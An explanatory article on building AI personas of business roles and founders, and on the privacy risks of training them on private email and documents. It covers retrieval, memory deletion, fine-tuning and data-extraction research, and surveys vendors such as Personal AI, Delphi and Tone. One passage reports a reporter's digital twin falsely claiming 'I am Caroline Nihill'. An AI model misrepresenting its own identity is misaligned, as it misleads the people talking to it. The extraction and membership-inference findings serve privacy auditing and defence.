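# AI personas for business roles, and the risks of training them on a founder's documents and voice

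## What is an AI persona for a business role, and how is it built?

An AI persona for a business role is a software agent that does part of a job, such as marketing, sales or technical leadership, using a company's instructions, documents and manner of speaking. Some personas represent a job, while others represent a specific person, most often a founder or senior executive, and answer questions or write messages in that person's name. NVIDIA defines personas as "digital representations of job functions or people", which covers both kinds.

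Each persona runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. To write a reply, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on the text so far, which engineers call the prompt, and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that its developer set during training. A company can therefore shape a persona by changing the prompt, using system prompts, retrieval and memory stores, or by changing the weights through fine-tuning. Voice cloning turns the finished text into speech without changing the prompt or the weights.

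A *role persona* is an AI agent with a job function and the instructions, data and tools to do it. Its standard is how well it does the job. A sales persona, for example, does well if it answers buyers correctly and books meetings, whoever it sounds like. A *founder persona* answers or writes as one named founder or executive. Its standard is fidelity, meaning how closely its answers match those the real person would give. A correct but bland answer is good enough from a role persona but a failure from a persona of a famously blunt founder.

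Products often combine the two. *From Persona to Personalization (2024)*, a survey of role-playing agents, distinguishes demographic personas (a type of person), character personas (a particular known figure) and individualized personas (a profile developed from one user's data), and notes that one agent can combine all three. Business personas usually involve a simpler mix. NVIDIA's main example is an AI telephone receptionist for a San Diego immigration law firm, combining a receptionist's role with the founder's knowledge of the law.

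### A firm of 12 people

Quayside, an invented company, sells berth-booking software to marinas. Joan Tarrant founded it, wrote the first version of the code and still closes the larger deals. The company has nine years of her email, her strategy notes, the code and recordings of her conference talks. It wants three agents: a marketing persona to draft posts and newsletters for the public, a sales persona to write to prospective customers, and a CTO (chief technology officer) persona to answer engineers' questions about the product's design. The CTO persona will answer in Joan's name, so it is both a role persona and a founder persona.

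What each persona may see depends mostly on who will read its answers. Personal AI's customer guide, *Organize your expertise with a Persona*, recommends settling a persona's objective, audience and content first, and warns that a firm's customers should not be able to get answers about its strategy documents. For Quayside, that means roughly the following.

| Material | Marketing persona | CTO persona | Sales persona |
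|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | Needs | Needs | Needs |
| Code | Never | Needs, once someone has stripped out passwords and keys | Never |
| Strategy notes: product plans | Only what Joan has announced | Needs | Only what Joan has announced |
| Strategy notes: lowest prices, fundraising, a possible sale of the firm | Never | Never | Never |
| Email with engineers about design | Never | Needs | Never |
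| Email with customers | Never | Bug reports only | Only threads with the customer it is writing to |
| Email about pay, health or legal disputes | Never | Never | Never |

Anything in the prompt of an agent that writes to buyers can end up in a reply to a buyer, including the lowest price. A human salesperson needs that figure, but Quayside would do better to keep it from the sales agent and put it in an ordinary program that checks each quote after the persona has drafted it.

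Email is the hardest material to sort, because people do not write it in categories. Suppose a colleague once asked Joan about a discount for Wexcombe Marina, and she replied, "Short answer: yes. £310 a month, no lower". The list price was £400. The message is in a folder named after the customer, so it goes into the sales persona's material by mistake, and Joan only notices and deletes it months later. How much the deletion helps depends on how Quayside built the persona.

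### System prompt

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the software places before every conversation. One persona template in NVIDIA's article opens "You are an advanced AI Trading Strategy Architect" and mentions more than 15 years of trading experience. The model has no such experience, but the sentence makes it more likely to write what an experienced trader would. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs (2024)*, another survey, describes putting the persona in the prompt as the main way to give a model a role, and attributes the method's appeal to its simplicity, since it needs no training.

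Quayside's system prompt might be a page long, describing the job and tone, listing some topics to refuse, and including a few of Joan's emails as samples of her style. The company stores this text in its own application. OpenAI used to host reusable prompts for its customers, but scheduled that feature to shut down on November 30, 2026 and told them to move the text into their application code. Edits take effect in the next conversation. If someone pasted the Wexcombe email into the prompt as a style sample, deleting the original from the archive would not remove the pasted copy.

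### Retrieval

Retrieval means searching a document store when a user asks a question and adding the passages found to the model's prompt. By default, according to OpenAI's *Vector Stores*, the company's service splits each file into chunks of up to 800 tokens, with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbouring chunks. It converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and indexes the embeddings in a database called a vector store. The service converts the user's question in the same way and returns the nearest chunks, at most ten unless the customer asks for more.

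Matching by meaning finds passages that a keyword search would miss. In OpenAI's example, someone asks when we went to the moon. A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 gets a similarity score of 65%, even though it shares no keywords with the question, while a sentence about eating a moon cake gets 28%. The store can also hold labels, such as a confidentiality level, and filter by them before it searches. Quayside would use these filters to enforce its table, which would work only if someone had labelled the Wexcombe email correctly.

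Deletion is more direct here than with any method that alters the model, because the weights don't change, but some steps are easy to miss. The command in OpenAI's *Delete vector store file* removes a file from the store but leaves it in the customer's account. The command in OpenAI's *Delete file* deletes the file and removes it from all vector stores. OpenAI warns that even after this, searches may return the removed content for a short period.

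A larger difficulty is that the fact may survive in other documents. *MemCut (2026)* tracked 456 facts in AI assistants' memory. In a system that keeps raw messages and writes no summaries, deleting the message that disclosed a fact cut the assistant's rate of correct answers from 91–95% to 57–60%. Across the memory systems in the study, 85–99% of the facts could still be recovered from the remaining records. Only 1.8% of the evidence for a fact came from the same session as its disclosure. When a language model also chose related records to delete, 39–76% of the facts were still recoverable. The study used assistants' conversation records, not business email, so the percentages will not apply to Joan's archive, but facts should survive there in the same way. For example, a £310 invoice and a thank-you note from the marina would reveal the price even after the original message was deleted.

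### Memory store

A memory store is a record of past conversations or facts that an agent writes as it works and later reads back, unlike a document store, whose contents people choose. NVIDIA describes a bakery's persona that recognises a caller and mentions the chocolate croissants she ordered a month earlier. The entries are stored in a database, usually the vendor's, often as both raw messages and summaries of them.

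Summaries complicate deletion because they can remain after their source is deleted. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from the chat history, so deleting a chat may leave behind a memory that came from it. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. If Quayside's sales persona used the Wexcombe email and then noted "Wexcombe: floor £310", Joan has to find and delete that note as well as the email.

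*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with made-up secrets. The researchers exposed an agent to a secret, built a summary from its records, deleted the source record and asked one plain question. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, returned the secret in about two thirds of cases. Matched agents that had never been exposed to the secret never produced it. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar test, which recovered the secret, a planted code, in only about 20% of cases. Much of the gap probably comes from the summaries. Saleh and colleagues joined the records word for word, while the summaries in the other test had dropped most of the planted codes before any deletion.

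Both groups reduced recovery to zero by also removing or rebuilding the summaries. However, the deletion test by Chen and colleagues covered only 50 cases, and Saleh and colleagues relied on a complete log of which summary came from which record, which a commercial product may not keep.

### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a chosen set of examples, which changes its weights. The customer supplies prompts and the replies it wants. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones. Quayside could take the examples from the archive, pairing each message Joan received with her answer.

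Training then lowers a quantity called the cross-entropy loss, which *Beyond Retrieval (2026)* also uses in the first stage of its method for personalising models. For a prompt $x$ and a reply made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the next token of the example, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The training program adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, which raises the probability of each next token in the examples.

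Suppose that, for the Wexcombe email, the untuned model gives the opening word "Short" a probability of 0.01, which adds 4.6 to the loss, and gives "310" a probability of 0.001, which adds 6.9. If training raises both probabilities to 0.5, each token adds only 0.7. The formula scores both tokens only by their probability, although "Short answer" is Joan's manner and "310" is a confidential price. Learning the price reduces the loss more because the price was less probable to begin with. This is why fine-tuning teaches style and content together. A firm that wants only the voice has to remove the names and figures from the examples before training. OpenAI also warns of overfitting, where a model memorises the examples instead of learning something more general from them.

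Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Weights*, measured how much of the individual gets into a model's weights. They trained a separate small set of weights for each of 150 people on web pages that the person had visited, then tested it on pages they had held back. Training raised the log-probability of the correct token in a person's held-back pages by an average of 0.38 nats, which multiplies its probability by about 1.46 (geometric average). The gain was only 0.107 nats larger than on other people's pages, or about 11% in probability, so most of it was generic. The participants had read these pages, not written them, so the result concerns a person's subject matter more than their voice.

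Such a small set of weights is called an adapter, and the usual recipe for making one is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds a correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with $r$ much smaller than either $d$ or $k$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r = 16$, the training program sets 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the matrix's 16.8 million. Microsoft uses LoRA in its commercial fine-tuning service. A vendor can run one shared model and load a different adapter for each customer. *Fints (2025)* points out that the vendor has to store and load all those adapters, and that they are slow to reflect changes in a person. If Joan rethinks her pricing, her adapter will reflect her old view until somebody trains it again.

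Adapters also depend on their base model. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models when it shuts down their base models. It closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new users in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from its remaining customers on January 6, 2027. Microsoft plans to keep offering fine-tuning for one of the same models, GPT-4.1, until it is retired.

Deleting a document is much harder once a model has been trained on it, because the model's weights don't contain the Wexcombe email as a passage that anyone could find and erase. Deleting the training file leaves the model running, and OpenAI's *Delete a fine-tuned model* describes a separate command for deleting the model. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines removal as exact when the weights follow the same probability distribution as those of a model retrained without the document.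 A model that only refuses to mention the price does not meet that test. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) makes the comparison by training adapters from the same base model, with the same settings and random seed, once with the unwanted documents and once without.

For a small firm with its own adapter, that comparison is also the practical remedy. Quayside can delete the adapter and train another without the email. Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach (2026) designed a system on this principle in *Separable Expert Architecture*. It keeps everything personal, including the adapter, in a 2–5 MB folder for each user, and deletes a user by deleting the folder. With the folder switched off, the output matched that of the unpersonalised model in 82–89% of checks, and the researchers attribute the failures to random variation in the generated text. The test involved only four synthetic users. Schneider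 and colleagues consider it computationally infeasible to remove one person's data without retraining when a vendor has mixed many customers' data into shared weights.

### Voice cloning

Voice cloning lets the persona speak, using a speech model that takes a sample of someone's voice and produces audio of that voice reading written text. Personal AI asks for about two minutes of speech, and Joan's talks would provide hours. On a telephone call, one program transcribes the caller's speech, the language model writes a reply, and the speech model reads it aloud. Personal AI advertises that its clones reflect a speaker's personality traits. A voice clone can imitate pace and intonation, but the words come from the language model.

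The vendor stores the recording separately from the clone made from it, which may be a compact numerical description of the voice or a tuned speech model. Deleting the recording therefore may not delete the clone. Any transcript of the talk also stays in the document store, where the persona can still retrieve it. The Wexcombe email does not affect the clone, but the persona could now read the price aloud in Joan's voice.

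### What "trained on your data" means

Engineers use "training" to mean changing a model's weights, but vendors use the word for all five methods. Personal AI calls uploading documents "training". Its software breaks each document into "memory blocks" and saves them, and the company says it then uses the blocks to train its own small language model. Its chief business officer, Jonathan Bikoff, told IT Brew reporter Caroline Nihill that the product combines small language models, retrieval and "some LLM access" (LLM stands for large language model). Nihill tried a digital twin of herself that she described as "trained on" her articles. Neither description makes clear whether those articles changed any weights or were only stored for retrieval.

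So a buyer can't tell from the phrase whether any weights changed, and "deleted" is nearly as vague. Xu and colleagues distinguish between deleting a source record, deleting an entry in an index or memory, blocking an answer, and removing a document's influence from the weights. None of these guarantees the others. A vendor could do any one of them and tell Joan in good faith that the Wexcombe email is gone. She would learn more by asking whether her documents helped produce any file of weights, whether other customers share that file, and what happens to it when she deletes an email.

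## Who sells and uses these personas, and what do they promise?

Joan could ask several kinds of vendor those questions. Some sell agents for a single job, such as telephone sales or LinkedIn posts, while others sell copies of individuals. Personal AI, which Suman Kanuganti, Sharon Zhang and Kristie Kaiser founded in 2020, sells both. Instead of using a specialist vendor, some executives have a copy built with a general model such as Anthropic's Claude.

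### Personal AI

A Personal AI account holds several personas, each with its own documents and audience. Kanuganti, the chief executive, uses five, according to Personal AI's *Personas for individual use*. One stores his favourite restaurants and films for family and close friends. His Chief of Staff drafts reports for the team and the board from company documents. The Storyteller gives journalists his personal stories, and the Seller answers investors and clients from a list of frequently asked questions. The Librarian keeps research notes for him and other researchers. The Seller and the Librarian cannot access each other's material.

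Companies can divide their accounts in the same way. Personal AI's *Personas for business use* describes an invented firm, Lumina Life, whose marketing persona writes for journalists using press releases and public product information. A strategy persona uses business reports and data from managers' meetings, and only executives and senior managers may talk to it. Another persona answers customers' questions using help articles. Quayside's table sets out much the same arrangement.

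The primary persona is the weak point, because Personal AI gives each sub-persona a separate memory bank but lets the primary persona combine them all. If Joan shared the primary persona with a marina by mistake, the marina could ask about anything in her account, including her lowest prices. Bikoff, the company's chief business officer, also told Nihill that he could instruct a persona to behave differently depending on its audience. This protects confidential material less than a separate memory bank does, because the persona can still access the material and only the instruction keeps it out of the reply.

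Personal AI calls the model behind each persona a personal language model, or PLM. Its document *The Differences Between Personal Language Models and Large Language Models* describes a PLM as an ensemble of models with GPT and BERT architectures. (GPT models write text, while BERT models mostly analyse it, for example to find relevant passages.) Customers can add, edit or delete the memory blocks that the PLM trains on. The company says its models are "grounded" rather than "pretrained". But one person's documents are far too little text to teach a model English, so some general training almost certainly comes first.

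These models were very small at the start. Weights & Biases' *How Personal AI Utilizes W&B to Empower Individuals With Personal Language Models*, a customer story from the time of Personal AI's MODEL-1, reports more than 3,000 personal models of around 125 million parameters each. At two bytes per parameter, each would take up about 250 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone. The smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 was about the same size. Personal AI's *What is the Small Language Model (SLM)?* contrasts the later MODEL-2 with Meta's Llama 3, at up to 75 billion parameters, but gives no figure for MODEL-2.

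Personal AI (2025) claimed in July that it could fine-tune a personal language model (PLM) in under five minutes. If that is right, at least some customers' documents change a model's weights.

### "No LLM"

In June 2025 the company launched a campaign under the slogan "No LLM". Personal AI's *From One-Size-Fits-All to Custom Built Models* (2025) presented PLMs as a smarter and safer choice than large language models for organisations that want privacy and control. On its campaign page, Personal AI promises personas "without the risks of hallucination or massive computing costs". (Hallucination is the invention of false statements by a model.)

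The "some LLM access" that Bikoff mentioned to Nihill is hard to reconcile with the slogan, and the company's own material supports him. *AI Personas*, a version of Personal AI's home page that seems to date from 2024, has a diagram in which a customer's question goes to a small language model and a large one side by side, and the large one connects to the internet when needed. In its July 2025 post, Personal AI compared its MODEL-3 to systems in which small models do the specialised work and use large ones selectively.

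Kanuganti has not really hidden this. He took the idea for the slogan from Salesforce's 1999 "No Software" campaign, and *From GPUs to PLMs* (Kanuganti, 2025) points out the irony that Salesforce is one of the largest software companies. In the launch release he said that LLMs "aren't going away". The slogan therefore expresses a preference for small models rather than describing what is in the product. Joan's concern is how much the large model receives. If it gets the retrieved passages along with the question, her strategy notes may pass through another company's servers, and she would want to know which company and how long it keeps them.

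Nihill's demonstration was also an informal test of the promise about hallucination. When she asked her digital twin about anything outside technology journalism, it declined to answer and said it had let Caroline know. When she asked whether it had spoken to Caroline directly, it replied, "I am Caroline Nihill", though it later called itself her AI persona. Limiting the twin to her articles kept it on topic but did not stop it from making a plainly false statement about itself.

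The company's efficiency figures are hard to assess. Its campaign page advertises a 50% increase in efficiency and more than 13 hours saved per employee, but doesn't give a period. On the older home page, the 13 hours were per week. The company doesn't explain on either page how it measured the savings. G2's *Personal.AI Pricing Overview* lists the enterprise plan as starting at $60,000 a year, which would be $5,000 for each of Quayside's 12 people.

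In 2026 the company turned to telephone networks. In *Personal AI's Memory Platform*, Kanuganti (2026) proposed running small models across telecom networks and claimed up to 40 times better token economics than large models on central servers. On October 20, 2026, Personal AI (2026) announced MODEL-4, which it describes as an operating system that lets telecom operators offer AI on every subscriber's line. In a podcast interview, Let's Get Digital's *Will AI Replace the Org Chart?*, Kanuganti said he sells through telecom companies because he expects their industry's heavy regulation to protect people's data. The host had found role personas on the company's website for jobs from chief executive to human resources, so the telecom business has not entirely replaced the older product.

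### Copies that a company's own staff consult

Personal AI's most detailed customer story is about Salomon, a French maker of running shoes and ski equipment. According to Personal AI (2025), the persona of Salomon's chief executive, Guillaume Meyzenq, was built only from his internal communications, strategy documents, public interviews and answers to the media. It runs on Salomon's infrastructure. The communications team uses it to prepare for interviews and develop messages, and staff can ask it questions that Meyzenq has no time to answer.

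CNN's Lisa Eadicicco reported in *Want to get ahead?* (2025) that about 40 people at Salomon had access to the persona and that new hires used it most. Jean-Yves Couput, an adviser to Meyzenq, told her that the company wanted him to be available to every employee at any hour. It also wanted to preserve his knowledge in case he left. Couput recalled that Personal AI finished the persona within days of receiving the documents.

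Personal AI's headline claims that Salomon cut communications time by 75%. Couput's estimate, quoted further down, is a gain of 50–75% in "speed, accuracy, and consistency", so the headline uses the top of his range. Neither figure comes with a baseline. Accuracy could not have risen by 50% if more than two thirds of the answers were already right, unless he meant a cut in errors. On the "No LLM" page, his quotation applies the same range to inventory management and employee onboarding as well. These figures are best treated as a satisfied customer's impression that a vendor chose to advertise. The same goes for the vendor's statement that Salomon's model "doesn't hallucinate", for which it offers no test.

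Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, used Claude to build an AI copy of himself. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), he gave it his podcast interviews, his public writing and internal communications, at first only to help him draft. He liked the results enough to open it to Circle's more than 1,000 employees, who can now test ideas on the copy before bringing them to him. He calls it the "Jeremy Allaire skill". In Claude's software, a skill is a folder of instructions and reference files that the model reads when they are relevant to a task. If Allaire means the word in that sense, his copy works entirely through the prompt and he has not changed the model's weights, although the article says he "trained" it.

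Building such a copy can take little work. Alex Alonso, the chief data and analytics officer of the Society for Human Resource Management, told Eadicicco that he made a chatbot of his chief executive, Johnny Taylor Jr., in about four hours spread over six weeks. He built it from emails and public appearances. He asks the bot to criticise his ideas before he presents them to Taylor, and described the results as a "work in progress".

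Uber's staff use "Dara AI", a copy of their chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, for the same purpose. They rehearse presentations with it before the real meeting, Khosrowshahi said on a podcast quoted in HR Grapevine's *Clone wars*. According to the same article, from May 2026, Meta was developing a photorealistic avatar of its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, that employees could talk to in place of some meetings. That is more ambitious than a video avatar that only reads a script, such as the one that delivered the prepared remarks of Customers Bank's chief executive on an earnings call.

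Others want to copy ordinary employees. Sensay, a startup mentioned in the Straits Times article, plans to build AI versions of departing staff that capture what they know and serve as a kind of consultant after they leave. Such a copy would need much the same material as a CTO persona at Quayside, including years of work email that the employee never meant for a wider audience.

Privacy risk depends more on the combination of private sources and a wide audience than on the fame of the person copied. Salomon's persona contains strategy documents, but only about 40 people could question it in 2025. Allaire's contains internal communications, and everyone at Circle can question it. Unless someone removed the sensitive messages, a junior employee could in principle ask about something Allaire had told only his board.

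### Copies that outsiders can talk to

Delphi, a startup, sells what it calls "digital minds", mainly to people who want to be available to the public. It had 14 people in June 2025, according to Fast Company's *Meet Delphi, an AI startup that lets experts turn themselves into chatbots* (2025). It raised $16 million that year in a round led by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Customers upload social media posts, videos, podcasts and websites, and can answer questions about themselves. Delphi then produces a double that people can reach by text, voice or video call.

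Delphi's chief executive, Dara Ladjevardian, explained the company's method in *Delphi's Dara Ladjevardian*, an interview on the podcast of Sequoia Capital, one of its investors. The software builds a knowledge graph, a database of items and the connections between them. For example, it can connect an event in someone's life to the rule of thumb they took from it. Each connection can have a weight for how likely the person would be to say such a thing, and the graph changes as the person publishes new material.

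Customers choose how freely the double may answer. On the strictest setting, it uses only their own material, and only where that directly answers the question. Ladjevardian thinks this suits people such as Mark Hyman, a doctor. Another setting lets it add information from the internet. He considers a third setting the most powerful. It also limits the double to the person's own material, but lets it predict what they would say about something new. His example is a digital version of his grandfather, who never spoke about AI but wrote about starting an oil business in Iran at an uncertain time. If someone asks the double how to run an AI company, it can apply what the grandfather wrote about uncertainty. The answer is then an opinion he never expressed, even if it fits his principles.

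The owner of a Delphi double can read every conversation callers have with it, or have the software report when someone important calls, such as a journalist or a potential customer. Ladjevardian uses his own double to screen people who want to meet him, and one job candidate had talked to it before the interview.

Ladjevardian says some customers make millions of dollars by selling time with their doubles. Other reported uses are more modest. Lenny Rachitsky, who writes a product management newsletter with more than 1.2 million subscribers, has a Delphi double called Lennybot that holds about 100 conversations a day. He later became an adviser to Delphi, so he is not a neutral customer. Greg Buzek, a retail analyst, charges $30 a month for a chatbot of himself that discusses some of the research he sells to companies.

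Klarna, a Swedish payments company, opened a phone line in June 2025 where anyone could talk to an AI copy of its chief executive and co-founder, Sebastian Siemiatkowski. The company told Eadicicco that it had used his "real voice, communication style, and insights", and HR Grapevine names his podcast appearances as the training material. People made more than 3,000 calls, many about how the app works, payment options and refunds. A role persona for customer service, given the right help articles, could answer those questions just as well in any voice.

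After budget cuts, Klarna's chief marketing officer, David Sandström, made an AI copy of himself that employees could phone to complain. He called it a "venting machine" and said he no longer wanted to hear "the whining" in meetings. HR Grapevine reports that the copy is designed to be agreeable and apologetic. Although it has his name, it is meant to absorb complaints, and it would do that less well if it answered as he really might.

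It is unclear how much demand there is for copies of people. Kanuganti told Eadicicco that Personal AI began to see more of it in late 2024, and a consultant at FTI Consulting had also noticed growing interest, but Chuck Reynolds of LEK Consulting had seen clients ask only about AI agents, not doubles. Adam Dorrell, chief executive of the software company CustomerGauge, trained a double on about two million words of his own material and hoped it would answer questions from potential buyers. The Star's *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to the AI me* reports that he was impressed by it, but the idea did not take off.

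### Personas for marketing, sales and technology

Imagine AI is a service that writes LinkedIn posts for executives at companies that sell to other businesses. It prepares a "persona report" of more than 100 pages on each executive, drawing on transcripts, interviews, podcast appearances, earlier posts and conversations. It then uses the report to write marketing posts in the executive's name, which have to sound like that person. Several executives at the same firm post on one theme from a shared calendar, with the chief executive presenting the vision and the head of sales providing the proof.

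The startup investor Y Combinator's page on the company, *Imagine AI*, gives two versions of the company's results. One lists more than 50 client companies and 1,400 hours of executive time saved, and the other more than 40 companies and 10,400 hours. Both attribute $31 million in client revenue to the service, without giving a method for separating sales that the posts caused from sales that would have happened anyway. The company also claims to cut content creation time by 95%, but going from an hour to five minutes, as in its own examples, is a cut of 92%. Every client gets a "dedicated" content engineer, although Y Combinator lists a team of five.

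The sales example is Tone, which launched on November 16, 2026. Its founder is Jordan Belfort, the former stockbroker behind *The Wolf of Wall Street*, who pleaded guilty to fraud and money laundering and served 22 months in prison. *'Wolf of Wall Street' Jordan Belfort on his AI salespeople* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes 16 artificial voices, male and female, that use Belfort's techniques of intonation. A voice may turn a statement into a question to show interest, or speak quietly to suggest that an offer is scarce. Tone is a role persona because its voices use Belfort's methods without imitating Belfort himself.

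Belfort argues that Tone is more reliable than human salespeople because companies can control what it says, but he admits that it struggles with complicated conversations. A reply has to come within 500 to 600 milliseconds to sound natural, and the model has only about 100 of those to process the question and work out an answer, which rules out larger, slower models. Belfort expects faster chips and better models to solve this problem within a year. The company had about $1 million in revenue at launch and had raised about $10 million, of which he estimates roughly 70% came from friends and family.

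Personal AI's *About us* lists ten AI personas among 20 people. One of them is Q, the "CTO Pup", whose tasks include the technical roadmap, system architecture and security. The same page lists a human chief technology officer, Sharon Zhang, as well as a human vice-president of engineering and a compliance analyst, so Q's job description probably overstates what it decides. The AI chief financial officer has the same description as the AI chief operating officer, including the wrong title.

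The company does not mention source code in its description of Q. The technology persona at its invented firm, Lumina Life, works from guides to good IT practice and instructions for office software. Those documents would suit a helpdesk, but not the CTO persona Joan wants.

The following table compares the main products and copies.

| Product or user | Role or person imitated | Source material | Building method | Audience |
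|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal AI, Kanuganti's personas | Chief of staff, storyteller, seller and others | Company documents, personal stories, FAQs, research notes | Separate memory banks, small models, retrieval, some large-model access | A different group for each persona |
| Personal AI, Q | Chief technology officer | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Personal AI's team |
| Salomon | Guillaume Meyzenq, chief executive | Internal communications, strategy documents, interviews, media answers | Personal AI's PLM on Salomon's infrastructure | About 40 staff in 2025 |
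| Circle | Jeremy Allaire, chief executive | Podcasts, public writing, internal communications | A "skill" built with Claude | All staff, more than 1,000 |
| Uber | Dara Khosrowshahi, chief executive | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Staff rehearsing presentations |
| Meta (planned) | Mark Zuckerberg, founder and chief executive | Not disclosed | Photorealistic avatar | Staff |
| Delphi | Any customer who signs up | Posts, videos, podcasts, websites, answers to questions | Knowledge graph with adjustable strictness | Whoever the customer allows |
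| Klarna, chief executive's line | Sebastian Siemiatkowski, co-founder | Podcast appearances, recorded voice | Voice chatbot | Anyone who calls |
| Klarna, marketing chief's line | David Sandström | Not disclosed | Voice chatbot, agreeable by design | Staff |
| Imagine AI | Executives, for marketing | Transcripts, interviews, podcasts, posts, conversations | Persona reports of 100 pages or more, with human editors | LinkedIn readers |
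| Tone | Salesperson | Belfort's sales techniques | 16 synthetic voices with fast models | People who receive sales calls |

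## Can private documents come back out of the model?

If Quayside fine-tuned its sales persona on Joan's archive, the model may have memorised the Wexcombe email and be able to reproduce specific details, such as the £310 price.

An outsider might use extraction to recover the text of a document, or a detail from it, from a model like this. Membership inference shows only that a document was in the training set, but that can be damaging too. A competitor who confirmed that the training set included a draft agreement to sell Quayside would know that Joan had considered selling, even without reading the draft.

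An attacker can extract text by having the model write a great deal, or continue a passage that resembles the training documents, and then searching the output for real details. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) did this in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, using versions of GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on documents containing personal details. They generated about 4 million tokens from an empty prompt. From the largest model they tested, they recovered 23% of the personal details in a set of human rights cases and 7% of those in emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. They excluded any detail that GPT-2 also produced without the fine-tuning. The Enron figure is the closer guide to Joan's archive, although GPT-2 dates from 2019.

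Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular document. A model usually assigns higher probabilities to text it was trained on, so an attacker compares the model's probabilities for the document with those expected for an unseen one. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) identified 66.3% of the training passages of a fine-tuned GPT-2 while wrongly flagging only 1% of other passages. The best earlier method identified 17.5%. Their method needs the model's token probabilities. A marina exchanging emails with the sales persona would never see these, but the company hosting the model could compute them.

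A test can identify which texts a model was trained on without predicting which ones it will reproduce. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, used a membership score that, in several models, ranked a training example above an unseen one more than 96% of the time. When they used the same score to predict which training details a model would reproduce, it ranked them correctly only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A vendor that reports only a membership test has therefore not shown Joan which of her documents the model could reproduce.

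A correct answer doesn't prove memorisation either. Anyone who knows Joan Tarrant's name and her company's web address can guess her email address. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the reported leakage was this kind of guessing, using multilingual models and web pages in 32 languages. The largest model completed about 1% of email addresses when given the text that preceded them in the training data. On average, 90% of each recovered address already appeared in that text, compared with 50% of each address it missed. Among addresses with little overlap, the recovery rate was almost zero.

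That is good evidence against some alarming claims about general models trained on the web, but it is less reassuring for a model fine-tuned on a small private archive, where each document has far more influence on the weights.

### What makes a model memorise

Fine-tuned models are much more likely to reproduce private details that are repeated in their training data. Noor and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about 1 to 2 billion parameters with LoRA adapters and planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the training data, each between one and 50 times. They gave each model the words that preceded a detail and checked whether it produced the detail. The models rarely reproduced details that appeared once. With ten copies, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 64% and Gemma-2-2B 88%, while Gemma-3-1B reproduced almost none until 20 copies and reached 62% at 50. In a further test that used the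 same 50 details at every repetition level, Gemma-2-2B reproduced none at one copy and 90% at ten.

The Wexcombe price could easily appear ten times in the training data without anyone noticing, because email programs quote earlier messages in every reply. If Joan and the marina exchanged nine more emails in that thread, "£310 a month" may be in all of them. Stripping out quoted text before training takes little work and would remove most of those copies.

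The length of training also matters. Noor and colleagues trained on their data three times, so a detail with ten copies was repeated 30 times. A single email would be repeated as often if Quayside trained for 30 rounds, which someone might do with a small archive to make the voice more convincing. The two cases may not be equivalent, but *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that memorisation kept rising until training had run roughly ten times as long as the model needed to reach its best performance on held-out text, then levelled off. Smaller training sets and higher learning rates (larger adjustments to the weights at each step) also increased memorisation. Model size had no consistent effect when training stopped at the point of best performance.

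Stopping there is standard practice and removes much of the memorisation, but it protects rare details least. The stopping point depends on the average loss over the held-out text, and a few confidential figures barely affect that average. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues showed this by mixing a small number of unpredictable four-digit numbers into an ordinary training set. The model kept improving on the ordinary examples for several rounds, so training continued, and each round gave it another chance to memorise the numbers. When the numbers made up the smallest share of the training set, the model memorised them much more strongly than when it trained on them alone.

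Their measure of memorisation also offers a way to separate Joan's voice from her secrets. They split the training documents into two halves and train one model on each. For a token $y_t$ in a document from the first half, the measure is

$$\log p_{\theta}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability under the model that saw the document and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the model that saw only the other half. Suppose the first model gives "Short", the opening of Joan's reply, a probability of 0.5. Joan writes "Short answer" all the time, so the second model has learned the habit too and gives it 0.4. The difference is only 0.2. For "310" the first model also gives 0.5, but the second has never seen the price and gives 0.001, for a difference of 6.2.

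Ustaomeroglu and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss wherever the difference exceeds a threshold, so the model can learn the habit but gains little from learning the price. The method doesn't require anyone to mark the secrets first. In tests on student essays and clinical cases, it removed most of the memorisation with little loss of accuracy. The drawbacks for a small firm are that the finished model learns from only half the documents, and that the method isn't guaranteed to stop an attacker who knows about it.

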